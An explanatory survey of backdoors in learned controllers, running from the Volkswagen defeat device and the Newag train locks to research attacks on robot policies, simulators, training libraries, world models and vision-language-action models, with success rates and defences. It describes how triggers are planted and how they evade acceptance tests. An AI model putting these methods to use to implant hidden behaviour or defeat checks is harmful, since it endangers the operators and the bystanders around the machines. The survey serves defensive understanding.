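# Backdoors and trigger-conditioned behaviour in learned control systems

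## What trigger-conditioned behaviour is and why it matters in a controller

Trigger-conditioned behaviour is behaviour that a system shows only when it receives a particular input or sequence of inputs. Otherwise the system does what its owner expects, so a test that omits the trigger won't reveal the behaviour. Security researchers study it as a form of sabotage, and safety engineers encounter it as an unintended fault. Both now have to deal with it in machines controlled by trained neural networks, where the older method of finding it by reading the program mostly fails.

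A controller is a function that turns measurements into commands for a machine. In a warehouse robot, the measurements may be position and heading, and the commands may be two wheel speeds. Engineers can write this function by hand or train a neural network to compute it. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, the function is usually called a policy. The controller and the machine form a closed loop, in which each command moves the machine and so changes the measurements the controller uses to compute its next command.

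The trigger is the input, or sequence of inputs, that switches the controller's behaviour, and the payload is what the controller does once the trigger is present. If someone deliberately put the pair into a learned system, it is a backdoor, which some papers call a Trojan. Clean performance is how well the controller does its job without the trigger. A competent saboteur keeps clean performance intact, so the person approving the controller cannot tell from a good score on ordinary trials whether it is sound or compromised.

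Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write this down as two conditions. Let x be the input at some moment and π(·|x) the probabilities that a policy gives to the possible actions. Let f_δ be the operation that inserts the trigger δ into an input. A backdoored policy π^bd then stands in this relation to a clean policy π^cl and to a target policy π^tar of the attacker's choosing:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot|x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot|x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot|f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot|f_\delta(x))$$

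A backdoored policy stays close to the clean policy on ordinary inputs and close to the target policy on triggered inputs. For a controller that always gives the same command for the same input, "close" means that the commands nearly agree. The definition sets no tolerance, and how much disagreement is harmless depends on the machine. It also compares policies input by input, while most tests report an average over whole runs. That average is weaker evidence because two policies can have the same average and still disagree badly on a few inputs.

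### Two cases from hand-written software

Nothing in these conditions requires a neural network. Two well-documented cases in real machines come from conventional code.

Regulators test a car's emissions by running it through a published speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, a stand that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected that profile. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reconstructs the mechanism from engine firmware and the supplier's block diagrams, which circulate among car tuners. When the engine started, a function named "acoustic condition" set a variable to "test" if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. By 2009 the firmware held seven pairs of curves, each giving the minimum and maximum distance that a car following a given profile could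 have covered at each moment. Once the car's distance had gone outside every pair, the function cancelled the test setting, and the engine switched to a regime with weaker emission control.

The clean regime was the default, so a recognition error caused some loss of engine performance but never exposed the device. Some firmware from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel angle. According to DieselNet, the American criminal charges describe a reversal in the same year, after which the car started in "street mode" and switched to "dyno mode" when the software recognised a test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, counts about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States and puts their nitrogen oxide emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

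In Volkswagen's cars, almost all real driving triggered the high-emission regime, but the test did not. A trigger can be this common and still go undetected if it is absent from the test, which is easy to arrange when the test is published.

The device came to light through questions about emissions in use, not through anyone reading the code. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, a 2014 analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised those questions, and regulators demanded an explanation. Volkswagen first denied using such a device, then admitted it in September 2015. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felony counts, with a penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

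Reading code let Contag and colleagues search for defeat devices at scale. Their tool searches firmware for the tell-tale paired curves, and it flagged 406 of 926 firmware images as potential defeat devices. It finds only devices of that design. In the Fiat 500X, the team manually found a simple timer that made one emission-control process run less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after engine start. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied having any mechanism to detect a test and had not acknowledged the timer when the paper appeared.

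The other case concerns trains made by the Polish company Newag, which disputes the findings. In 2022 an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), overhauled the first of eleven Newag Impuls trains and reassembled it according to the manual. The train would not move, although its on-board computer showed it as ready to run. The next train would not move either. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), they copied the memory of several on-board computers, compared working trains with ones that would not move, and looked for values that were set in one group and zero in the other. Changing those values got a train moving, but finding out why it had stopped took months more.

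The researchers reported several trigger conditions in the code. One version disabled a train that had spent at least ten days inside any of several GPS rectangles, each drawn around a repair workshop. Other versions locked the train after someone installed a replacement component with a new serial number, or produced a breakdown after a million kilometres. 404 Media's *Polish hackers explain exactly how they fixed trains that the manufacturer bricked* also describes a lock that took effect after a train had stood idle for 21 days. The group analysed the software of 29 trains and found something that the operating instructions did not mention in 24 of them.

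A planted trigger can fail to do what its author intended. One of these conditions made the train report a compressor failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. Its author probably meant "from 21 November 2021 on", but as written the condition holds only on 21–30 November and 21–31 December of each year from 2021. The train was out of service on those dates in 2021, returned in January 2022 and ran without trouble until 21 November 2022, when it reported the failure of a compressor that the mechanics found to be sound.

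Newag denies all the allegations. Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023) reported that the company blamed interventions by third parties, and Railway Technology quotes a company statement that calls the allegations "slander from our competition". Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reports that Newag also argued that maintenance brings in only about 5% of its revenue, that it had no physical access to the delivered trains and that the control software works without an internet connection. The points about access and connection are weak against the published code, since a lock that depends on the date or on GPS needs neither. By March 2026 Newag was suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, according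 to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), which also mentions an inquiry by the Polish competition authority.

In both cases analysts could identify the trigger because a programmer had written it into the code. The train software contained the coordinates 53.13845 and 17.99011, which the researchers recognised as a place in Bydgoszcz next to a competitor's workshop. A trained network has no such line of code, because its behaviour comes from thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a dependence on location is spread over many of them. An analyst can read every weight exactly and still not know at which coordinates the output changes.

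### A wheeled robot with a second network

*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow completely. A robot with two driven wheels checks the stock in a shop and returns now and then to a charging station, where it also corrects its estimate of its position. Its controller computes two wheel speeds from five numbers: the robot's position (x_r, y_r), its heading θ and the coordinates of the goal (x_d, y_d).

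The original controller is a hand-written rule that splits the distance to the goal into a part straight ahead of the robot, e_x, and a part to the side, e_y. It sets the forward speed to v = 0.2·e_x and the turning rate to w = 3·e_y, then converts these into wheel speeds. Younesi and colleagues used this rule to drive a simulated robot to 200 random targets, recorded about 100,000 pairs of situation and command, and trained a neural network to give the same commands. Learning to imitate recorded examples in this way is called behavioural cloning. They calculated each controller's tracking error by multiplying the distance between robot and goal at each time step by the length of the step, then adding up the results over a whole test path. The original controller scored 54.82 and the clone 57.84, about 5.5% worse. Neither controller had a backdoor, so these figures show that the clone is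 a fair copy but don't measure how well a backdoor hides in it.

The backdoor is a second, much smaller network beside the clone. Going by the published layer sizes, the clone has roughly 100,000 weights and biases and the addition about 4,600. In the paper's scenario someone in the supply chain adds it after training, which is only one of several routes. The small network receives the same five numbers and returns a single multiplier m, and the robot's wheels get

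$$\omega_l' = m\,\omega_l, \qquad \omega_r' = m\,\omega_r$$

m is close to 1 nearly everywhere, so the clone's commands pass through unchanged. The trigger is a 20 by 20 cm square around the charging point. Younesi and colleagues made two versions with different payloads. In one, m drops to 0 inside the square and the robot stands still. In the other, m jumps to 10 and the wheels turn ten times as fast as they should.

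Studies of backdoors often report an attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs. A multiplier m can take any value in a range, so Younesi and colleagues instead used an activity measure, which is the average deviation of m from its normal value divided by the width of its range.

| Payload | Activity inside the square | Activity outside |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill (m = 0) | 0.901 | 0.011 |
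| Tenfold speed (m = 10) | 0.925 | 0.034 |

The separation is clear, but the 0.034 is less favourable to the attacker than it looks. If the range for that payload is 1 to 10, m was off by about 0.3 on average, or 30% of the commanded speed. Younesi and colleagues report that m stays near 1 until the robot reaches the square, so most of the deviation presumably occurs close to its edge. A careful comparison of wheel speeds might still detect it.

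The trigger in this example is also easier to find by testing than a determined attacker's would be. The square is tiny compared with the shop floor, but the robot drives into it every time it recharges, so an acceptance test with one complete recharge would set off the trigger. The chance of finding a trigger this way depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the controller meets in use. The attack in the paper relies on people mistaking the result for a malfunction. The paper also mentions narrower triggers, such as one particular heading combined with one particular goal, that ordinary driving would hardly ever produce. The number of trials needed to say anything about these narrower triggers can be calculated.

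All of this happened in a simulation that moves an ideal robot in steps of 0.2 seconds and does not model mass, motor limits or sensor noise. A real motor might not deliver ten times the speed. The result shows that the construction works in principle, but not how much damage a real robot would do.

Younesi and colleagues concede that a few lines of ordinary code would have the same effect as their extra network, and that a code audit would catch those lines more easily. They expect the network to pass as a benign module. That seems a little optimistic, because anyone who compared the delivered design with the specified one would notice a second branch that multiplies the wheel commands. But a reviewer could not tell from the weights which inputs move the multiplier away from 1, and if an attacker trained the same behaviour into the main network, there would be no extra branch to notice.

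### What differs from a misled image classifier

Research on backdoors began mostly with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture a label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label when, for example, a small patch appears in the picture. Backdoors differ in several ways when the network controls a machine.

A controller's output is continuous, so there is no list of wrong outputs to check one by one. A payload can be as large as a tenfold increase in speed or as small as a 2% drift. Younesi and colleagues point out that a well-known method for exposing backdoors in classifiers does not carry over directly, because it examines one label at a time.

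The outputs also feed back into the inputs. Yu and colleagues note that the dynamics of the environment can turn small shifts in behaviour into catastrophic outcomes. The effect depends on the loop, though, and the robot shows how. When it drives straight at its goal under the original rule, the remaining distance e changes in each time step as

$$e_{k+1} = (1 - 0.04\,m)\,e_k$$

With m = 1 the robot closes 4% of the gap per step. A single wrong command does little harm here, because the controller corrects the error after the next measurement. A payload that persists changes the control loop. With m = 0 the robot stops inside the trigger square, so the trigger stays present and the robot never moves again. In the simulation it stopped about 9 cm from the charging point. With m = 10 the robot closes 40% of the gap per step, so along a straight line it still arrives, but abruptly. Ten centimetres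 from the goal, the rule gives a speed of 2 cm per second and the payload raises it to 20. Whether that injures anyone depends on the robot's weight and on what is next to the charger, and the network contains no information about either.

Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, which are present in a single time step, from sequential triggers, which extend over several. An instant trigger can be a patch in a camera image or a state of the machine, such as its position. A sequential trigger can be a pattern of measurements over time or a series of moves by another agent. Sequential triggers are harder to find by testing, because a series of ordinary measurements can be a trigger even when no single measurement is. A trigger can also occur without anyone tampering with a sensor. In the shop, the robot's own route takes it to the square, and the attacker in the paper has no access to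 the robot at that point.

### Planted and unplanted triggers

Training can also create a trigger by accident. An unplanted trigger is a rare input that causes dangerous behaviour nobody intended. The condition on ordinary inputs still holds, but nobody chose a target policy. There is only a set of inputs on which the controller departs from what a sound one would do.

A planted trigger and an accidental fault can look the same from the outside, and a speed limit on the wheels works against both. A passed test is weaker evidence against a planted trigger, because whoever plants it may know the test and place the trigger outside it, as Volkswagen did with great precision using its curves. An accidental fault is not placed to avoid tests, so tests drawn at random from the operational profile have a fair chance of hitting it, in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Functional-safety standards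 define "latent fault" more narrowly than the everyday phrase suggests.

It can be hard to establish intent even when the mechanism is known. Contag and colleagues note that from 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit, which regulators missed because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

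## How a backdoor gets into a learned controller

The shop robot in Younesi and colleagues' simulation carried its backdoor in a small network added after training. An attacker can also plant a backdoor earlier, in the recordings, the rewards, the simulator or the training program. A buyer needs to know which of these an outsider could have touched, because a safeguard for one often does nothing for the others. For example, comparing the delivered weights with the trainer's copy won't expose a backdoor if someone tampered with the simulator before training, because both copies will contain it.

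In reinforcement learning, a policy receives a state, which describes the machine and its surroundings, and returns an action. A simulator calculates the next state, and a reward function scores the step. The training program stores these steps and adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total reward. Each part of this loop can come from a different supplier. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) map the parts onto SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains. They separate the sources of code and pretrained models, the library components, the people who assemble them, the training run, the package that carries the finished weights, and the deployment environment. They call the earliest compromised stage the point of infection. If a library is compromised, infection dates from when someone added it to the project, even though the backdoor forms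 later, during training.

### Recorded data and rewards

Some controllers learn from recordings instead of live trial and error. An attacker then needs only to alter or add to the dataset, without changing the training code, the simulator or the machine. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites BAFFLE, an attack that makes the trained agent perform much worse by changing a small fraction of a fixed dataset.

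The matching control is data provenance, a record of who made each recording, when and on which machine, with a cryptographic fingerprint taken at the time. This catches later edits but not a contributor who deliberately drives the machine badly whenever the trigger is in view, because those recordings are genuine. Training a second policy without that contributor's data and comparing the two would be a more direct check, though it would take a lot of extra training if there are many contributors.

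Most of the early work altered rewards. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) count TrojDRL (2019) among the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. The TrojDRL attacker inserts the trigger into some training states and replaces the reward there with a fixed bonus for the desired action and a fixed penalty for any other. The victims were agents that played Atari games. In BackdooRL (2021), the victim plays a competitive game, and the opponent's moves are the trigger that makes it fail. This attacker needs full control of the training procedure, which is much more access than TrojDRL requires.

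Rathbun and colleagues proved that fixed bonuses cannot work in every task. If ignoring the trigger leads to large rewards later, these outweigh the bonus and the policy never learns the payload. In other tasks, the bonus makes a slower route more rewarding, which harms clean performance. Their attack, SleeperNets, alters selected steps in the record of a training episode after the episode ends, taking the later rewards into account. They prove that the best policy for the altered training problem always takes the attacker's action in triggered states and is still the best policy for the original task in ordinary ones. Practical training only approximates the best policy, so the proof gives a reason to expect the attack to work but does not guarantee it in a given case.

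They tested the attack in six simulated tasks, including merging on a highway, racing a car and trading Bitcoin. Its success rate, averaged over three training runs, was 100% in every task. The success rate of a version of TrojDRL that did not change the agent's actions ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%. The poisoned agents' clean return, meaning the total reward without the trigger, was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. That lowest figure has a standard deviation of 25.4 points, so the claim that the poisoned agent performs as well as a clean one is only approximate for that task.

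To get the 100% figure, the team recorded an ordinary episode, put the trigger into every state and calculated how likely the policy was to choose the target action. This measures the policy's response to recorded states, but doesn't show where the machine would end up in closed loop.

SleeperNets requires an intruder on the training machine who can read and change states and rewards, which is a strong assumption for an outsider. Afterwards, the task, the learning algorithm and the delivered package look normal. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems, and they concede that the altered rewards can grow large enough to stand out. A buyer could go further and recalculate every reward from a log of states and actions, provided that the log comes straight from the simulator and not from the infected machine. Spot checks are not enough, because the attack succeeded with less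 than 0.05% of the training steps poisoned, and at that rate a random sample of 1,000 steps would contain fewer than one poisoned step on average.

### The simulator

Common robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive actions and return states, and the customer's own code calculates the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who publishes a rigged simulator can still implant a backdoor, even without being able to read or change the rewards.

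The attack works because random actions do badly in nearly every task worth automating. The simulator occasionally inserts the trigger into the state it returns. If the policy responds with anything other than the target action, the simulator replaces the policy's actions with random ones for a while, and the customer's reward function gives a low score. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't intervene. Training therefore teaches the policy to take the target action when it sees the trigger. The simulated physics stay correct throughout, and only the link between the commanded and executed actions is broken.

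In the tasks below, a triggered command counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are standard MuJoCo tasks with simple simulated bodies. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot crosses the path of another, and in Waiter a robot carries a ball to a table.

| Simulated task | Attack success | Clean return, backdoored | Clean return, unpoisoned |
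|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

The attack lowered clean return by 6% in Half Cheetah, which is about the normal difference between two training runs, and by 11% in Waiter, although Rathbun and colleagues say that it does not reduce clean return in the three MuJoCo tasks. A buyer without an unpoisoned policy for comparison would have no reason to find either result suspicious. In four Atari games, the attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%.

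The trigger in the MuJoCo tasks was an extra number that the experimenters appended to the state, and no sensor on a real machine would supply it. Those figures therefore show that the training method works, but not whether a realistic trigger would. Intersection and Waiter are better evidence of that because their policies use depth images. The team also ran both policies on physical robots. With the trigger in view, the wheeled robot accelerated, hardly turned and crashed, and the waiter robot swung sharply left and dropped the ball. The behaviour can therefore carry over to hardware, although the team had built the simulated and real rooms to be nearly identical. They present the runs as recordings and velocity plots, without a success rate, so it is unclear how often the behaviour would carry over.

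As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can search for malicious behaviour, though they add that this is not infallible. Developers routinely randomise a simulation's physics and appearance so that the policy copes with the real world, and an attacker can hide the rigged steps among these variations. Detectors that need clean training data for comparison don't help, because the data come from the simulator.

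A defender could also feed the logged states and actions into a second simulator and look for steps where the motion doesn't fit the command. In these experiments, the random actions took up about 0.1% to 2.3% of training steps, depending on the task. Deliberate variation of the physics would produce false alarms, and nobody has reported trying this check.

### The training program, or the whole training job

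A buyer who outsources training, or downloads a finished policy, gives the other party control of everything at once. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, study this case for safe reinforcement learning, where each step has a cost as well as a reward. The policy π should earn as much as possible while its expected total cost stays below a limit κ:

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa$$

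In the experiments, a simulated car, point or four-legged "ant" had to reach a goal among eight hazard zones and five vases, with a cost limit of 25. The attacker first trains a safe policy, which keeps the expected total cost, V_c, within the limit, and an unsafe one, which is trained only to maximise the expected total reward, V_r. The backdoored policy then learns to act like the safe policy in ordinary scenes and like the unsafe one when the vases stand in a certain arrangement. Training also pushes its behaviour away from that of whichever policy is wrong for the scene.

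The payload is unusual in that the robot still reaches the goal, but it drives through the hazards to get there. A monitor that measures only task success would not detect this.

Guo and colleagues judge backdoors by two yes-or-no criteria and don't report an attack success rate. They call a backdoor effective if the average cost with the trigger is above both the limit and the cost without it, and stealthy if the trigger doesn't lower the reward and the cost without it stays within the limit. In their table, 40 of 45 combinations of robot, training method and attack frequency met both criteria, but weak attacks count the same as strong ones. In one combination the average cost rose from 22.9 to 55.2, which is a clear hazard. Another counted as a success although its average cost rose only from 24.99 to 25.78 and single episodes varied by about 30.

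With the vases in the trigger arrangement, the unpoisoned policies' average cost rose by at most about 3 points and in several cases fell, so the arrangement itself doesn't make the task dangerous. In ordinary scenes, the unpoisoned policy for the point robot broke the limit with an average cost of 28.2, while its backdoored counterpart stayed at 22.9 with slightly less reward. A buyer who compared the two on ordinary trials would have picked the backdoored one as safer.

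*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports measured rates from physical trials. The team trained policies in simulation and ran them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the lidar readings. The payload made the robot turn left or right, stop, or drive straight at an obstacle. The team used two common learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and also trained policies with earlier attacks for comparison.

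| Policy on the physical robot | Clean success, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Clean success, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets reached 100% attack success in six simulations but only 21.3% and 11.9% here. High success rates in simulation are a poor guide to what a backdoor does on a real machine, at least for attacks that weren't designed for one. The comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who invented the rival method and had little reason to tune the older ones. They also don't give the number of trials. If there were 50 per cell, a clean success rate of 89% would be statistically indistinguishable from 91%. They attribute the older attacks'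 failures to lidar readings and camera conditions that change from run to run, but their experiments don't separate these causes. Poisoning more of the training raised attack success to 89.4% but cut clean success to 81.6%, which makes the backdoor easier to notice.

The paper describes an attacker who can only insert trigger images into a small share of the training data. But its procedure requires control of the training program, because after each ordinary update it runs another one that pushes the policy's commands towards the attacker's on triggered images. The 83.5% figure therefore applies to an attacker who runs or has altered the training code, and doesn't show what poisoned data alone can do.

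An outsider can get into the training program through a library. Vyas and colleagues put a backdoor into the rollout buffer, the component that stores the agent's experience between the simulator and the learning step. Developers rarely open it, because small changes to such code can ruin training. The altered buffer tampers with stored observations and rewards but leaves the policy's architecture and the developer's scripts unchanged. Anyone who retrains from scratch with the same buffer gets the backdoor again, even with a different network. Vyas and colleagues conclude that their attack defeats every defence based on retraining, but this is true only while the defender keeps using the infected buffer. Replacing the library with a fresh copy from a trusted source, checked against a published fingerprint, removes the infected buffer.

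### Finished weights and added modules

Post-training attacks need neither training data nor a simulator. In the other attack by Vyas and colleagues, the attacker takes a published policy, changes a small number of its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. The changes create a path through the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs and forces the action the attacker chose when the trigger appears. This takes minutes on a graphics processor instead of hours or days, and leaves the network's architecture and file format unchanged.

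Vyas and colleagues tested both of their attacks on six Atari games. In the AAAI version of the paper (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026), they claim results that rival the best training-time attacks and report that the weight changes also evaded two detectors. They say the method should extend to continuous commands, but Atari games use a small set of discrete actions, so these results are weak evidence that the attacks would work on a motor controller.

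Signing the weights is a good defence against this route. The trainer signs the file as soon as training ends. Changing any weight after that invalidates the signature, so the machine won't load the file. The buyer must get the trainer's key through a separate channel, because someone who uploads a doctored copy under a similar name can sign it with their own key. The check also catches a module added after signing, such as the second network in the shop robot, but not one the supplier added before signing.

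### A supplied world model

Some controllers use a world model instead of mapping measurements directly to commands. A world model is a learned simulator that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts how an action will change that state. A buyer can download such a model and train a policy on its predictions, or use a planner that searches possible action sequences and executes the first step of the best one.

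Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, poisoned only the model that the buyer downloads. The buyer's data, goals, rewards and controller are clean, and the trigger never appears during the buyer's training. The poisoned model maps any image containing the trigger to one region of its internal state, where it predicts good outcomes for the action the attacker wants and bad outcomes for others. The buyer's own training or planning then leads to that action. The attacker must know whether the buyer will train a policy or use a planner, since each needs a different attack, but doesn't need to know the task.

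The first four rows of the table are planner tasks, scored by success rate. The others are walking and running tasks with a trained policy, scored by return.

| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81% | 78.0% | 10.7% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| PushT | 90% | 82.0% | 1.3% |
| Cube | 72% | 66.7% | 24.7% |
| Walker walk | 957.8 | 961.3 | 41.9 |
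| Cheetah run | 874.4 | 860.6 | 0.7 |
| Quadruped walk | 697.4 | 519.1 | 208.9 |
| Walker run | 490.7 | 445.2 | 40.2 |

A strange image might make any controller fail, so these figures alone don't prove a backdoor. Riaño and colleagues tested this by showing the same trigger to controllers built on clean world models. The Walker walk score was 940 with and without the trigger, and the Cheetah run score went from 887 to 875. In the planner tasks, they measured how closely the triggered action matched the attacker's chosen direction, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no relation. The clean models scored about 0 and the poisoned ones between 0.69 and 0.95. These matched controls make the study more convincing than most in the field, because they rule out the trigger alone as the cause.

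In Walker run, the buyer trained for a different task from the one the attacker had prepared. Only four of the six joints followed the attacker's target, and the other two went the opposite way. Performance still collapsed, so for a safety case the attacker's partial control is hardly better than full control.

Quadruped walk lost about a quarter of its clean return, which a buyer with a reference figure would notice. The standard checks of image reconstruction and prediction error on clean data are less helpful. Three of four poisoned models fell within the range of seven independently trained clean models, and the fourth stood out. Four models are too few to estimate how often these checks reveal poisoning. The checks also require several clean models for comparison, which someone who downloads a model because training is too expensive won't have.

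The effect lasted only as long as the trigger did. In one Reacher test, the planner returned to its original goal as soon as the trigger disappeared and completed the task every time. An investigator who examined the robot after an incident would find it working normally, with no sign of the trigger unless the robot had recorded its camera images.

All of this happened in simulation, with triggers applied digitally to the image or rendered by the simulator. Buyers who train the controller themselves, on their own data, can still inherit the backdoor from the world model, the one part they didn't train. The world model therefore needs the same provenance records and signature as a finished policy, and a buyer who doesn't trust its maker has to train another or get one elsewhere.

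### What can serve as a trigger

The studies use five kinds of trigger, which differ in who or what can set them off.

| Trigger | Example | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Single time step | A pattern in one frame of an Atari game | Someone alters a sensor reading or image |
| Sequence | A pattern of measurements over time | Someone alters several readings, or ordinary readings occur in that order |
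| Another agent's behaviour | The opponent's moves in BackdooRL | Any vehicle, robot or person nearby |
| Physical object | The floor patch of Huang and colleagues, the vases of Guo and colleagues | Anyone who can place or move objects |
| Machine state | The shop robot's position at the charger | The machine's own operation |

The kinds of trigger in the table overlap because the table classifies them by both duration and origin. An opponent's moves also form a sequence, and a floor patch may be in view for one step or a hundred. Origin matters more than duration when defending a deployed controller. Authenticating sensor data stops an attacker from injecting false readings, but it doesn't stop the camera from picking up a real object placed on the floor as a trigger.

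Rathbun and colleagues mention an earlier attack on recurrent networks in which the backdoor still works after the trigger has left the input. This is possible because recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next. If the payload comes after the trigger has gone, a recording that starts with the first wrong command would miss the trigger.

### How realistic the access is

Vyas and colleagues criticise earlier attacks as impractical because they require someone to break into a secure training system. This criticism is fair for outsiders, but a contractor who trains the policy already has this access, and a cloud provider or disgruntled employee has some of it. A threat model that researchers call strong may therefore simply describe the buyer's supplier. An attacker can also publish a rigged simulator, library or world model without breaking in, but must wait for someone to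 use it and can't easily choose the victim.

Most of the evidence still comes from simulations. PNAct, both attacks by Vyas and colleagues, and the poisoned world models were tested only there. Two teams put backdoored policies on physical robots, but only Huang and colleagues report success rates for them, which come from one type of robot in one indoor room.

None of these studies documents a case in which someone planted a backdoor in a deployed learned controller. The real incidents that Vyas and colleagues cite involve ordinary software. They include a malicious package that posed as a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library and a weakness in how the model-sharing site Hugging Face handled renamed projects. These incidents show that attackers can reach the channels used to distribute learned controllers. Volkswagen's engine software shows that a manufacturer may also have a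 motive to plant a backdoor. The lack of documented cases is only mild reassurance, because a successful backdoor leaves performance intact when the trigger is absent, and few operators have looked for one.

### Signing, reproducing and retraining

A valid signature shows the buyer that a policy file hasn't changed since the trainer signed it. Signing takes little effort and is worth requiring, but it doesn't detect backdoors introduced during training, so a policy trained in a rigged simulator can still have a valid signature.

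Reproducible training lets a third party check how a policy was produced. The supplier hands over the code, the data, the simulator, all version numbers and the random seeds, and the third party runs the training again. If the result behaves differently from the delivered policy, the delivered policy didn't come from the declared process. This would expose weights altered after training, or an undeclared training step like the one PNAct needs. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from run to run, so the weights often won't match exactly, and the third party may have to compare the two policies' commands over many states instead. That comparison can miss a rare trigger. If the declared simulator or library is itself the source of the backdoor, the second run will reproduce it.

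Independent retraining replaces parts instead of rerunning them, and it helps only against backdoors in the parts replaced. Training new weights from the same poisoned buffer, or a new controller on the same poisoned world model, leaves the buyer with the same risk. Replacing everything produces a different policy, which needs its own acceptance tests and may perform worse. For most buyers it makes sense to list the parts that came from outside and start by replacing the one from the supplier they trust least.

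## Backdoors in robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Few robot operators can afford to train one from scratch, so most of the model usually comes from outside the organisation. This makes it difficult for a buyer to replace the parts they trust least.

### How the models are built and who supplies the parts

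Developers build a vision-language-action model from a vision-language model, a large network that has already learned to relate pictures to text. They fine-tune this network, which means they continue its training, on a smaller dataset of demonstrations. Each demonstration records a robot doing a task, often under a person's remote control, and includes the images, the instruction and the command at each step. For an arm with a gripper, *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents each command as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

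The models produce these numbers in different ways. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts one bin after another, much as a language model predicts the next word. These bins are called action tokens. The model π0 instead calculates a short stretch of continuous movement at once. As An, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlowHijack*, it starts from random numbers A₀ and changes them along a learned direction v_θ:

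$$\frac{dA_\tau}{d\tau} = v_\theta(A_\tau, o_t, \tau), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

Here o_t stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position. The variable τ measures progress through the calculation, not time, and A₁ is the finished movement. A backdoor in such a model can show up as a slightly displaced path, and a defence that looks for suspicious action tokens cannot detect it because the model produces no such tokens.

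Reused weights and shared demonstrations both give attackers a way to insert a backdoor. OpenVLA and π0 are public, and An and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes a public model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. Every robot built on that version can inherit the backdoor. In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker is a company that trains the model for the buyer. Demonstrations are slow to record, so laboratories pool them, and a malicious contributor may need to poison only a few. LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that most of these studies use, has 50 demonstrations per task, so one poisoned demonstration per task makes up 2% of the data.

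### From a failed task to a chosen one

The backdoor in *BadVLA* only makes the robot fail. The team tested three triggers, a patch in the image and two ordinary objects, on four groups of LIBERO tasks. In ten of the twelve combinations the triggered robot completed no task at all, and in the other two it completed 5%. Unpoisoned models still completed at least 93% with the same triggers in view, so the objects themselves weren't a distraction. The paper calculates attack success as

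$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{S^0_{\text{trig}}}\right)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^0_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

where S is the share of tasks that the backdoored model completes, with or without the trigger, and S⁰ is the share for an unpoisoned model. A score of 98.2% can therefore mean that every triggered trial failed and that the model kept 98.2% of its normal ability.

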